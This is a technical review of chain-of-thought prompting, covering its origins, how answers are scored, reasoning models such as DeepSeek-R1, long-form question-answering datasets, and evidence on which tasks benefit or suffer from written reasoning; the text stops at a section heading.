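# Chain-of-thought prompting and its use for long-form question answering

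## What are chain-of-thought prompting and long-form question answering?

Chain-of-thought prompting is a technique for getting a language model to write out intermediate reasoning before answering. A team at Google Research named it in 2022 and tried it on questions with short, checkable answers, such as arithmetic word problems. Long-form question answering is the task of answering a question in several sentences or more, such as explaining how jellyfish manage without brains. In arithmetic, an evaluator can test whether reasoning first helps by counting right answers. For a paragraph about jellyfish, it is less clear what counts as right, or even what an answer "without reasoning" would look like.

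### How a language model writes an answer

A language model is a program that estimates how probable a piece of text is. It writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A decoding rule picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, write this probability as π(y_t | x, y_1:t−1), where y_t is token number t, x is the query, and y_1:t−1 are the tokens the model has already produced. The simplest decoding rule, greedy decoding, always picks the most probable token. Other rules draw at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

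Each token therefore depends only on what comes before it, so a calculation can influence an answer only if it precedes the answer. A model that works this way cannot go back and change a token, though it can write a correction later.

A prompt is the text that a user gives the model. It may contain only a question, or it may also include an instruction and exemplars, which are solved examples placed before the question. Researchers call a prompt with a few exemplars "few-shot" and a prompt with none "zero-shot". Unlike training, prompting does not change the model's internal parameters.

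### One problem, three prompts

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces chain-of-thought prompting with a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and then buys 6 more. The task is to work out how many apples it has now.

The baseline for comparison is a direct answer, which has no written reasoning before it. The prompt opens with an example question about Roger, who has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of 3, and gives only the answer, 11. A question about a cafeteria follows. The model copies the pattern and answers 27, which is wrong, and without any working the reader can't tell how it went wrong.

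For the chain-of-thought version, Wei and colleagues change only the exemplar. Its answer now includes the steps: Roger started with 5 balls, two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model again copies the pattern. It writes that 23 − 20 = 3 apples were left after lunch, that 3 + 6 = 9, and that the answer is 9.

Wei and colleagues define a chain of thought as a series of intermediate reasoning steps in natural language that lead to the final output. Each example in their prompts contains an input, a chain of thought, and an output, while ordinary few-shot prompting leaves out the chain of thought. They considered calling this part a solution or an explanation but decided against it, partly because explanations usually come after an answer. They wrote eight examples by hand, without tuning the wording, and used them for every arithmetic test except a multiple-choice one, for which they took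 four examples from that test's training data.

A few months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) removed the exemplars. Its prompt is the question followed by the start of a reply, "Let's think step by step." The model then continues the reply, likely with a series of steps. On the cafeteria problem, a successful continuation would be much like the one above, first finding that 3 apples are left and then reaching the answer of 9. The same sentence is used for arithmetic, date puzzles and common-sense questions, whereas new exemplars have to be written for new kinds of task.

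Leaving out exemplars has a small drawback. Exemplars all end with the same wording, so they show the model how to finish as well as how to reason. With only an instruction, the model may stop reasoning anywhere and bury the result in the middle of a sentence. Kojima and colleagues therefore call the model twice. The first call produces the reasoning. The second contains the question, the reasoning and a new cue, "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", so the model only has to supply the number. For a multiple-choice question, the cue becomes "Therefore, among A through E, the answer is". Their direct-answer condition ends in nearly the same cue but omits the reasoning, which keeps the two conditions similar.

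### From text to a score

A program then has to find the answer in the model's text. Kojima and colleagues used crude rules for this. For a numerical question, the program deletes commas and takes the first number, so a reply of "probably 375 and 376" counts as 375. For multiple choice, it takes the first capital letter that could be an option, and for a yes-or-no question, the first "yes" or "no". With few-shot prompts, it searches the text after the phrase "The answer is", or backwards from the end of the text if the phrase is missing. The program then compares this answer with a reference answer, and the model's accuracy is the share of questions on which the two match.

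This procedure gives no credit for reasoning. In one example from Kojima and colleagues, the question was where a well-used toy car is likely to be. The model's output placed the car in a child's room and the room in a house, then gave "house" as the answer. The reference answer was "child's room", so the reply was marked wrong, although few people would call the reasoning foolish. Another question was about what is necessary for getting in shape, and the model answered with three options, B, C and D. The first-letter rule takes only B, which happened to be the reference answer, so this reply was marked correct.

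More recent experiments often have the model put its final answer in a marked box. This makes the answer easier to find but creates a new kind of error, since a model may have the right number and leave it outside the box. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, therefore score replies in two ways, one that requires the format and one that accepts a correct answer anywhere in the reply. All such methods depend on the answer being a short string with a known correct value. Answers of this kind, including numbers, options, names and phrases, are called "short-form answers".

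### Rationales, scratchpads and reasoning models

The idea of writing out the working before the answer predates the name "chain of thought". Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, collected more than 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, each with a written rationale. About a third came from practice material for exams such as the GMAT and GRE, and crowdworkers wrote the rest, using those problems as a pattern. One problem asks for the probability of drawing two kings from a pack of 52 cards. The rationale gives 1,326 possible pairs of cards and 6 pairs of kings, divides 6 by 1,326 to get 1/221, and selects option C. The researchers trained a model to produce the rationale first and the letter of the option as the last token. The model did this by writing a small program whose instructions either printed a word or did some arithmetic.

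Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, did something similar with a "scratchpad", text between two tags that comes before the answer. To add 29 and 57, the model first writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 and carries 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 and carries nothing, and it writes 86 after the closing tag. They put spaces between the digits so that each would be a separate token. They added the scratchpad because a model otherwise has a fixed amount of computation in which to produce its answer, however hard the problem. Most of their models learned the format through training, with 100,000 worked examples for addition. For evaluating polynomials, they also tried putting four worked examples in the prompt of a model that had not been trained for that task, which is already close to few-shot chain-of-thought prompting.

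Scratchpads and chains of thought both keep earlier results in the text, where the model can draw on them when it writes later ones. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a recent survey, separates the two by describing a scratchpad as a workspace for storing and reusing results and a chain of thought as merely a list of intermediate values, but this distinction seems thin. The more practical difference is that Wei and colleagues used ordinary sentences instead of a fixed notation, and needed neither a training set of rationales nor a specially trained model. Kojima and colleagues credit Reynolds and McDonell with a forerunner of the zero-shot instruction, the 2021 prompt "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps", which Reynolds and McDonell had not tested systematically.

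Since 2024, developers have trained models to write a long chain of thought before answering, without being prompted to do so. These are called reasoning models. They usually learn this through reinforcement learning, which scores a model's attempts and adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced an early example, o1, but gave little detail about its training. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gave much more detail about how such a model is trained.

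DeepSeek, a Chinese company, began with a model trained only to predict text. It put each training question into a template with instructions to write the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. The model made 16 attempts at each question. Each attempt received one reward for a correct final answer and another, equally weighted, for following the format. The training procedure then scored each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all 16 attempts follow the format, 4 are correct, and the reward for a correct answer is 1. The average reward for correctness is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable.

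The reward did not depend on the content or length of the reasoning. The chains of thought still grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and the model began to check its work and start over. In one example, it stops partway through an equation, writes "Wait, wait. Wait." and goes back over its steps. Yeo and colleagues use the term "long chain of thought" only for unusually long text in which the model also explores several paths, returns to an earlier point, or finds and corrects its own mistakes.

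The output of the first version, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek added more training stages to address this, which also extended the method to general requests, where no rule can check the answer. For these requests, a second model scored the helpfulness of only the final text that the user would read. It was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model had compared. R1's training therefore rewarded reasoning that led to correct answers in mathematics and code, and to answers that another model scored highly in most other fields.

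Many current models have a thinking mode, a setting that turns built-in reasoning on or off. Anthropic lets users turn thinking off in Claude Sonnet 5 and, except at the highest effort levels, in Claude Opus 5. In the newer Claude Fable 5.2, thinking is always available, and the model determines when and how much to use it. Ariel and colleagues note that the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning turned off. For these models, comparing a prompt that asks for steps with one that doesn't no longer tests the effect of reasoning against a model that isn't reasoning.

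### Questions that need a paragraph

Most question-answering research in the 2010s dealt with short answers. In SQuAD, a widely used dataset from that period, the average answer is about three words long. In *ELI5*, Fan, Jernite and colleagues (2019) built the first large dataset for long-form question answering, which they describe as a task that requires elaborate and in-depth answers to open-ended questions. They took the questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for explanations in simple language. They kept 272,000 questions that readers had voted up and used the most popular answer to each as the reference. These answers average 130 words, or between six and seven sentences. Nearly half of the questions are "why" questions and over a quarter are "how" questions, and they often come with a paragraph explaining exactly what the asker wants to know.

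Fan and colleagues also gathered web pages for each question and cut them down to extracts of about 860 words. In the 500 cases they checked, the extracts contained a complete answer 65% of the time. A system that receives such documents is open-book, and one that relies only on its training is closed-book. Reasoning could help an open-book system select and combine passages, whereas a closed-book system must first recall the facts.

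For 63% of the ELI5 questions, at least one other answer also won enough votes from the forum's readers to count as valid. Long-form questions typically have several acceptable answers, so an evaluator can't extract the answer from a paragraph with a rule such as taking the first number or the first capital letter.

*ASQA* (Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues, 2022) presents 6,316 questions that seem to call for a short factual answer but are ambiguous. For example, the question of who ruled France in 1830 has two answers, because a revolution that year replaced Charles X with Louis-Philippe. Listing only the two names would be correct but not very helpful. Stelmakh and colleagues therefore asked trained annotators to write a fluent paragraph, based on Wikipedia, that includes the short answer to each reading of the question and explains where the ambiguity comes from and how the answers relate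 to each other. The paragraphs average 65 words.

ASQA answers are easier to check than ELI5 answers, since a paragraph that mentions only one of the two kings is incomplete. They also vary less from person to person. Stelmakh and colleagues measured the overlap in wording between two people's answers to the same question, and the score was 49.6 for ASQA and 16.9 for ELI5. They add that the ASQA annotators worked from a shared list of short answers, which probably raised their score. The two collections still cover a useful range of long answers, because much of an ASQA answer is a set of required facts, while an ELI5 answer is an explanation, which will differ even among people who all understand the subject.

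Much of a long answer does not directly answer the question. In *How Do We Answer Complex Questions*, Xu, Li and Choi (2022) had linguistics students label 3,900 sentences from 640 long answers, taken from ELI5, Wikipedia passages, and a project in which people wrote answers after searching the web. The students gave each sentence one of six roles: summarising the answer, elaborating on it, giving an example, adding background, announcing how the answer would proceed, or doing something miscellaneous such as naming a source. Xu and colleagues report that around half of the sentences do not directly answer the question, though their table of roles puts the share a little lower, at 37% to 44% depending on the source. The boundary is unclear because the students often disagreed about whether a sentence belonged to the answer or to its background.

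An answer to the cafeteria problem only needs the right number, but reasoning first could improve a long answer in several ways. It might correct the central claim, produce a better example, supply background that the reader lacks, or put the sentences in a more sensible order.

### Where the reasoning can go

Fan and colleagues illustrate their collection with the question "How do Jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems?" The forum's answer begins by correcting the premise, explaining that jellyfish have no brain but do have a rough nervous system and innate behaviours. A model answering this question can put reasoning in any of three places.

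A model can reason in a hidden part before the answer. Given a question about jellyfish, it might note that the question assumes something false, recall that jellyfish have nerve cells and a ring of nerves, consider what an animal has to do to stay alive, and decide to open with the correction. OpenAI hid o1's raw chain of thought, showed users a summary, and trained the model to repeat any useful ideas in the answer. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, users of Claude Fable 5 never receive the raw reasoning either.

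The model can also write a visible plan before its answer. For a question about jellyfish, it might list what the animal senses, how the signals travel and how the body responds, and then write the paragraph. People seldom do this in answers of ordinary length. The closest thing in Xu and colleagues' data is a sentence that announces how the answer will proceed. Such sentences make up 1% of the ELI5 answers and 3% of those written after a web search. A plan is still easy to work with in an experiment, because an evaluator can remove it and judge only the answer.

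The remaining place for intermediate steps is the answer itself. The jellyfish paragraph explains that nerve cells respond to light and touch and pass signals around the body, and that the muscles respond to those signals, so the animal moves without any central organ to direct it. These steps lead to a conclusion, just as 23 − 20 = 3 leads to 9 in the cafeteria problem, but they are also what the person asked for. The cafeteria answer, 9, is complete without its steps, whereas the jellyfish paragraph without them would say only that jellyfish have a simple nervous system, and not how it works.

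Answering with reasoning and answering without it are hard to separate when answers are long. On short questions, an evaluator can get a direct answer in two ways. In the requested baseline, the evaluator asks the model for only the answer but leaves it free to write more. In the forced baseline, the evaluator starts the answer for the model and stops it after a few words. Ariel and colleagues found that the request often fails even on short questions, because many models write out their reasoning anyway. On questions that need long answers, asking for only the answer encourages an explanation, since the explanation is the answer. The forced baseline can't be used on these questions because a few words aren't enough for a paragraph.

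The test that Ariel and colleagues used to detect reasoning has the same problem. They counted a reply as containing reasoning if it included at least one step towards the answer that the question had not stated, such as a calculation, a deduction, or facts combined to reach a conclusion. This works well when the reply should be a single number, but almost any competent answer to a "how" or "why" question would pass, whatever the prompt asked for.

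In a chain of thought, the conclusion comes last, so every step can influence it. Long answers, however, typically put the summary near the beginning, examples in the middle and background towards the end, as Xu and colleagues observed. A model that follows this order states its main claim before writing the explanation, so the explanation can influence later sentences but not the claim. A hidden chain of thought or a plan can influence the claim because it is written first.

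The instruction "Let's think step by step", borrowed from arithmetic, can change both how a model reasons and how its answer is laid out. It does not specify where the reasoning should end and the answer begin. This hardly matters in arithmetic, where a second prompt extracts the number. In a long-form answer, the steps may appear in the text the reader sees, making it longer or turning it into a numbered list. If readers then prefer that answer, the cause may be better reasoning or a different layout.

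In practice, an experiment on long answers can vary the text that comes before the answer. The model either writes something first, hidden or visible, or immediately starts an answer that will itself contain some reasoning. The experiment then tests whether the extra writing improves an answer of a paragraph or more, for instance by making it more accurate, more complete or easier to follow, as it was meant to make answers to arithmetic problems right more often.

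## On which short-answer questions does it help?

Chain-of-thought prompting helps most on questions that take several steps of calculation or formal logic. On questions about common sense or general knowledge, it usually raises accuracy by only a few percentage points, and on some tasks it lowers accuracy. The evidence comes from more than a thousand comparisons in which the same model answered the same questions with and without a written chain of thought. Nearly all of these comparisons used questions whose answers a program can check.

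### The first results

Wei and colleagues tested five families of models in 2022, ranging from 350 million to 540 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Their hardest arithmetic test was GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. The largest model, PaLM 540B, got 17.9% of these problems right when the eight examples in its prompt gave only answers, and 56.9% when they also included reasoning. The best earlier score was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 trained on such problems and paired with a second model that checked its answers.

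The gain depended on how many steps a problem needed. MAWPS, an easier collection of word problems, includes some that take one operation and others that take several. PaLM 540B scored 94.1% on the single-operation problems with or without a chain of thought. On the problems with several operations, a chain of thought raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%.

Chain-of-thought prompting had uneven results on common-sense questions. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, PaLM 540B rose only from 78.1% to 79.9%, and the largest GPT-3 model fell from 79.5% to 73.5%. PaLM gained more on StrategyQA, rising from 68.6% to 77.8%. That test has yes-or-no questions that require unstated reasoning steps, such as whether a pear would sink in water. The largest gain was on a toy puzzle, joining the last letters of two words, where PaLM rose from 7.6% to almost 100%.

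Chain-of-thought prompting did not help small models. On GSM8K, it lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter version of LaMDA, another Google model, from 3.2% to 1.6%, and that of a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model from 4.0% to 2.4%. Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical steps, or repeated themselves and never reached an answer. Even a medium-sized model could write illogical steps. Asked how many 6-inch pieces a 4-foot wire makes, PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, whereas PaLM 540B converted 4 feet to 48 inches and got 8.

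Wei and colleagues put the threshold for a benefit at around 100 billion parameters. The threshold wasn't sharp even in their own data, where chain-of-thought prompting raised PaLM 62B's score on GSM8K from 9.6% to 29.9%. Sprague, Yin and colleagues found in *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) that it raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on the same test from 18.5% to 85.4%. Much smaller models now benefit probably because developers train them to follow instructions and write out solutions.

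In arithmetic, the wording of the exemplars mattered less than whether they contained reasoning. Three of the researchers each wrote chains of thought for the same eight questions. LaMDA 137B scored 14.3% to 17.6% on GSM8K with these exemplars, compared with 6.5% when the exemplars gave only answers. Wording mattered more on a puzzle about whether a coin is still heads up after some people flip it and others don't. Scores ranged from 71.4% to 99.6% depending on who wrote the exemplars, all above the 50% expected from guessing.

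From these results, Wei and colleagues suggested, as an intuition, that a chain of thought helps most when a task is hard and has several steps, when the model is large, and when making the model larger does little to improve its direct answers. Seven of their 12 datasets involved arithmetic or manipulating symbols, so they had limited evidence about other kinds of task.

### More than 100 papers

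By 2024, researchers were using chain-of-thought prompting on almost any task that seemed to require reasoning. Sprague and colleagues examined whether this was justified. They collected all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences on machine learning and language processing and kept the 516 that mentioned chain of thought at least twice. Of these, 110 compared it with direct answering on the same model and dataset, giving 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. When a paper tried several prompts, they used the best one for each condition.

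Sprague and colleagues sorted the comparisons into 14 categories by what the task involved, regardless of how well models did on it. The average gain was 14.2 points for symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 for mathematics and 6.9 for logic. Across all the other categories, including common sense, encyclopedic knowledge, reading comprehension and text classification, average accuracy was 56.8% with a chain of thought and 56.1% without. They didn't count that 0.7-point difference as a success, because a chain of thought uses extra computation that could be used for something else, such as combining the answers to several prompts.

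Some tasks outside mathematics and logic also showed large gains, but most of these turned out to involve one or the other. BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed collection with the largest gain, consists mainly of algorithmic, arithmetic and logical puzzles. The model solves one of its apparently spatial tasks by counting steps in each direction. Another apparent exception requires moral judgements on two separate scenarios, which the model has to combine into one answer option. A few gains had no such explanation, including one on judging the quality of dialogue, although other studies found no improvement on the similar task of scoring essays.

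A survey of the literature has weaknesses its authors couldn't remove, such as differences in how the papers built their direct-answer baselines. Ariel and colleagues found that in 16 of 20 published comparisons, nothing stopped the "direct" answer from containing reasoning, which would make the gains from chain-of-thought look smaller than they were. Sprague and colleagues also kept only results on a scale from 0 to 100, which excluded evaluations where a judge rates a text from, say, 1 to 5, as is often done for longer answers. The near-zero average gain outside mathematics and logic is therefore mostly evidence about short answers.

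### The same prompts on 14 models

Sprague and colleagues then ran their own experiments on 20 datasets with 14 models, ranging from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the strongest available. Each model received one prompt asking for an immediate answer and another asking it to reason step by step, without exemplars. To check that the models complied, the researchers recorded where in each reply the answer began. Immediate answers almost always began within the first 60 characters, leaving little room for reasoning, while step-by-step answers typically began several hundred characters in.

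They call a question symbolic if it translates naturally into a formal system that people agree on, as "12 × 4" translates into arithmetic. A question about where along a river one could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day is not symbolic, because there is no standard way to formalise it. The table gives average accuracy across the 14 models. "Soft reasoning" covers puzzles in ordinary language that go beyond simple common sense, such as questions from law-school admission tests.

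| Kind of question | Direct answer (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical | 22.6 | 50.2 | +27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2 | 56.1 | +10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 77.5 | +4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | 58.3 | 60.3 | +2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8 | 75.7 | +0.9 |

The mathematical average includes GPQA, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions on which there was no clear gain. Every model scored between 18% and 29% on GPQA with or without chain-of-thought prompting, close to what guessing among four options would give, so the result is weak evidence about reasoning. The gains on GSM8K alone were much larger than the average, though smaller for stronger models, which could already solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. GPT-4o rose by 37 points, from 58.8% to 95.8%, and Llama 3.1 8B rose by 67.

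Adding exemplars hardly changed which datasets benefited. Nor did the wording of the instruction, which Sprague and colleagues tested with four common versions on one model. The exception was a set of puzzles about assigning people to tasks based on their skills and how well they work together. With no exemplars, Llama 3.1 70B scored 65.2% with a chain of thought and 66.8% when answering directly. With one solved example in the prompt, it scored 89.2% with a chain of thought and 63.6% without. Sprague and colleagues think the last part of the procedure was hard to follow from the instructions and clearer in the example.

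### The equals-sign test

Most of the 4.2-point gain on knowledge questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to professional law, and from MMLU Pro, a harder version. The gain looks like an exception to the rule that only mathematics and logic benefit, but both tests mix many subjects, so Sprague and colleagues looked for a way to tell which questions had benefited. They trained a simple classifier on the words in the questions and the models' chains of thought, and found that checking whether either contained an equals sign worked just as well.

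For GPT-4o, 10.3% of MMLU questions fell into the group with an equals sign. These contributed 2.4 of the model's total gain of 4.2 points, and the remaining 89.7% contributed 1.8. Dividing each contribution by its group's share of the questions gives a gain of about 23 points on questions with an equals sign and 2 points on the others. The pattern also explains some odd results by subject, such as the large gain on business questions in MMLU Pro, many of which involve calculations with money.

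Sprague and colleagues write that as much as 95% of the gain from chain-of-thought on MMLU came from questions with an equals sign, but that figure is near the top of a wide range across the 14 models, whose median was about 62%. The share was 94% for Llama 3.1 70B, 58% for GPT-4o, and under 10% for Llama 2 7B, the weakest model, which gained about 6 points on questions both with and without an equals sign. On MMLU Pro, where around 40% of questions involved an equals sign, the share was more consistent across models, with a median of 89%. So calculation accounts for most of the gain in most models, but on MMLU a substantial part often came from questions without an equals sign.

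Users also can't use the test to decide beforehand whether to ask for reasoning, since the equals sign may appear only in the chain of thought, which means the test sorts questions partly by how the model solved them.

### Gains outside mathematics

A gain of a point or two might be noise, so Sprague and colleagues tested whether each model's gain on the 13 knowledge, common-sense and soft-reasoning datasets could be due to the particular questions included. They did this by repeatedly resampling the questions. With 14 models, this made 182 tests, enough for several to look significant by chance, so they divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 182, which gives about 0.00027.

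Of the 182 gains, 59 were statistically significant. Twenty-six of these were on MMLU and MMLU Pro, where calculation explains much of the improvement. Ten models improved significantly on StrategyQA and six on MuSR, a collection of long puzzles that includes the one about assigning people to tasks. The other significant gains were spread across other models and datasets. Because the threshold was strict, a result that missed it may still be a real but small gain.

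StrategyQA and MuSR are understandable exceptions, because their questions were designed to require several steps. In MuSR's murder mysteries, the culprit is the suspect with a motive, the means and an opportunity, and the model must find evidence for all three in a story. Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's accuracy on these mysteries from 70.8% to 87.6%. Sprague and colleagues call such puzzles semi-symbolic, because they rest on a formal rule that takes common sense to apply. StrategyQA has less formal structure, and some of the strongest models gained nothing from chain-of-thought prompting on it. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 55.8% to 66.1%, while GPT-4o's fell from 85.5% to 84.5%.

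Chain-of-thought prompting does not help with every question that takes several steps, however. The questions in MuSiQue link facts together, much like asking for the capital of the country whose scientist discovered penicillin. Chain-of-thought gave no overall gain on them, and Qwen 2 72B fell from 69.0% to 56.3%. Each step is easy once the model has the relevant fact, so there is little working to keep track of. This agrees with a further experiment in which Sprague and colleagues separated planning a solution from carrying it out and found that most of the benefit came from carrying it out.

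### Counting the steps

If a chain of thought helps a model keep track of its working, the benefit should grow with the number of steps that must happen in order. Kurtulush (2026) tested this in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* using serial depth, the number of steps that each depend on the result of the previous one. Adding five prices has some serial depth, while recalling the capital of France has almost none.

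The study used three open models from 2024, none of which has built-in reasoning. For direct answers, Kurtulush told the model to answer at once and cut it off after 32 tokens on most tests. The limit for a chain of thought was 2,048 tokens. Each model answered 800 questions from each of four tests, GSM8K, MATH (competition problems), MMLU and ARC-Challenge (school science questions). The fifth test, HumanEval, has 164 Python programming tasks, and its limit for direct answers was 256 tokens because a program doesn't fit into 32. The table shows accuracy without and with a chain of thought, in that order.

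| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Qwen 2.5 32B (%) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 | +60.6 |
| MATH | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 | +60.5 |
| MMLU | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 | +3.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 | +1.4 |
| HumanEval | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 | +1.2 |

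Even within a single test, a chain of thought helped more on problems that took more steps. Kurtulush grouped the GSM8K problems by the number of calculations in the reference solution. Answering directly, Qwen 2.5 32B got 54.2% of the one-step problems right, 18.0% of those with four to six steps, and 7.1% of those with seven or more. With a chain of thought, its accuracy stayed between 91% and 98% in every group. The group with the most steps has only 14 problems, but MATH shows the same trend. As the number of equations rises, direct accuracy falls from 45.5% to 15.4%, while accuracy with a chain of thought falls only from 88.3% to 82.7%. Comparing problems from one test is more convincing than comparing arithmetic with science questions, which differ in many ways besides the number of steps.

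A model told to answer directly might instead start working through an arithmetic problem and be cut off before it finishes, which would make direct answering look worse than it is. Kurtulush replies that 32 tokens were plenty on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but models are less likely to start calculating on those benchmarks. A result from Sprague and colleagues is more reassuring. Their models began their answers almost at once, and Llama 3.1 8B's direct score on GSM8K was similar, at 18.5% against Kurtulush's 13.8%. To check whether the models had memorised the problems, Kurtulush also changed the names and numbers in them, and chain-of-thought prompting still raised scores by 60 to 65 points.

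The results on knowledge questions are harder to interpret. In a plan registered before most of the data came in, Kurtulush predicted that a chain of thought would lower accuracy on MMLU or at best make no difference, but accuracy rose slightly. On ARC-Challenge, the models already scored up to 95% without reasoning, perhaps because they had seen some of the questions in training, so there was little room for improvement. Kurtulush also had no way to measure the depth of individual MMLU and ARC questions, and gave them all a depth of one.

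HumanEval doesn't fit the account well. A chain of thought lowered the smallest Qwen model's score by 28.7 points and raised the largest one's by 23.2. Without a chain of thought, the small model also beat the one more than four times its size, which suggests that something besides reasoning affected the scores. The breakdown of HumanEval by depth can't resolve this, because its figures for direct answers imply an overall accuracy of about 16%, while the main results give 62.2%. Kurtulush treats the small model's loss as real but unexplained.

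### Long documents

All these tests use fairly short questions, but a model may also have to find its answer in a document the length of a book. In *Chain-of-Thought Matters*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on 449 questions with inputs of roughly 10,000 to 128,000 tokens. Some questions were about real documents, including legal, financial and literary texts. For others, the researchers hid one or more facts in a long text for the model to find. They made every task multiple-choice so that they could score it by accuracy.

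The five larger models gained 2.0 points on average from a chain of thought when the input was under 32,000 tokens, 6.2 points between 32,000 and 96,000, and 5.8 points above that. On these figures the benefit rises once and then levels off, although Zhu and colleagues conclude that it grows with length. Individual models also vary a lot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 9.3 points on medium inputs and 1.6 on the longest, but the longest group had only 89 questions, so 1.6 points equals about one or two questions. The two small models showed no consistent gain.

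The effect depended on the task as well as the length of the text. Most models improved on questions about real documents and on a task that required combining three separate facts. When they only had to retrieve one hidden fact, they did not improve and some did worse, probably because they could already do this almost perfectly. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a long input adds steps because the model has to locate the relevant passages before it can use them. These steps involve no arithmetic, so the finding broadens the rule that Sprague and colleagues proposed. However, the finding concerns long inputs, and the answer was still a single letter.

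### Tasks on which reasoning hurts

Psychologists have long known that people do some things worse when they try to describe what they are doing. According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of research on reasoning, Liu and colleagues used such findings to identify settings where "thinking out loud" also makes language models less accurate. The survey concludes that verbal reasoning may be counterproductive on tasks that people do without being able to say how (implicit cognition).

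Models that take images as well as text can lose accuracy on perception tasks when they use a chain of thought. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) compares direct answers with chains of thought across a range of visual tasks. On average, a chain of thought lowered performance by 4.6% on locating a described object in a picture, 4.8% on counting objects, and 3.3% on questions that combine a picture with general knowledge. Writing out a count won't correct an error in how the model perceived the picture, even though counting looks like a step-by-step task that should benefit.

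Reasoning can also make a model's answers worse. *BrainBench* (2026) tests common sense with questions that invite mistakes. Longer thinking helped when the model had to look past the literal meaning of a remark to what the speaker intended. It hurt on questions about everyday physics and on those that depend on exactly what a word or phrase applies to, where it sometimes led the model away from a correct first answer.

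*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) similarly reports that, on questions about what other people know or believe, longer reasoning went with more wrong answers and a moderate amount did best. Length itself seems to do some of the harm, since limiting the number of thinking tokens reduced the problem, though part of the pattern could come from models thinking longer about harder questions. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), another survey, describes the same pattern more generally, with accuracy rising and then falling as reasoning gets longer.

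Even symbolic tasks don't always benefit. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tests highly symbolic operations on individual characters, such as recognising a palindrome. Turning on thinking mode made Qwen3.6-27B less accurate on palindromes and barely changed Gemma4-31B's accuracy on character tasks. The models were already close to perfect on several of these tasks, so reasoning had little room to improve their answers and could still introduce mistakes, for example in formatting. The single-operation problems in Wei and colleagues' tests and the single hidden fact in Zhu and colleagues' tests are similar cases.

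The results on common sense, other people's beliefs and palindromes come from models with built-in reasoning, so they show the effect of turning that reasoning on or letting it run longer. Prompting an ordinary model for a few steps may do less harm, but Sprague and colleagues found that prompting alone sometimes lowered scores too. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, dropped from 80.3% to 76.8% on common-sense questions.

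### A prediction for long answers

Most explanatory questions are not symbolic. To explain how jellyfish manage without brains, a model has to know some biology and put it clearly, but it doesn't have to carry the result of one calculation into the next. To explain who ruled France in 1830, it has to recall both kings and notice the ambiguity, and neither takes much reasoning. If such questions behave like short questions about knowledge and common sense, reasoning first should make the facts in a long answer only slightly more accurate, and may sometimes make them less accurate. The short-answer experiments can't confirm this prediction.

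The benefit should be larger when a paragraph depends on something the model has to work out. If the model gets the sums wrong, its whole explanation of which of two loans is cheaper will be wrong, and diagnosing why a program fails may require following its variables through many lines. Judging by the results on long documents, an open-book answer that draws on passages scattered over a long report should benefit too.

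The prediction could be too pessimistic for two reasons. First, short-answer tests score only the final choice, so they would not measure any improvement in how a long answer explains things. Second, the puzzles about assigning people to tasks show that a general instruction to reason can fail where a worked example succeeds. A model prompted only to think step by step about jellyfish may not produce the steps that would improve an explanation, and might do better with an example of how a good writer plans one.

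## Why would writing out steps improve an answer?

Writing out steps probably helps for more than one reason. In arithmetic, it lets a model store the result of one calculation and use it in the next. On factual questions that need no calculation, it seems to help the model retrieve what it learned in training. Any extra text also gives the model more computation, but in mathematics the content has mattered much more than the length.

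### Feeding results back in

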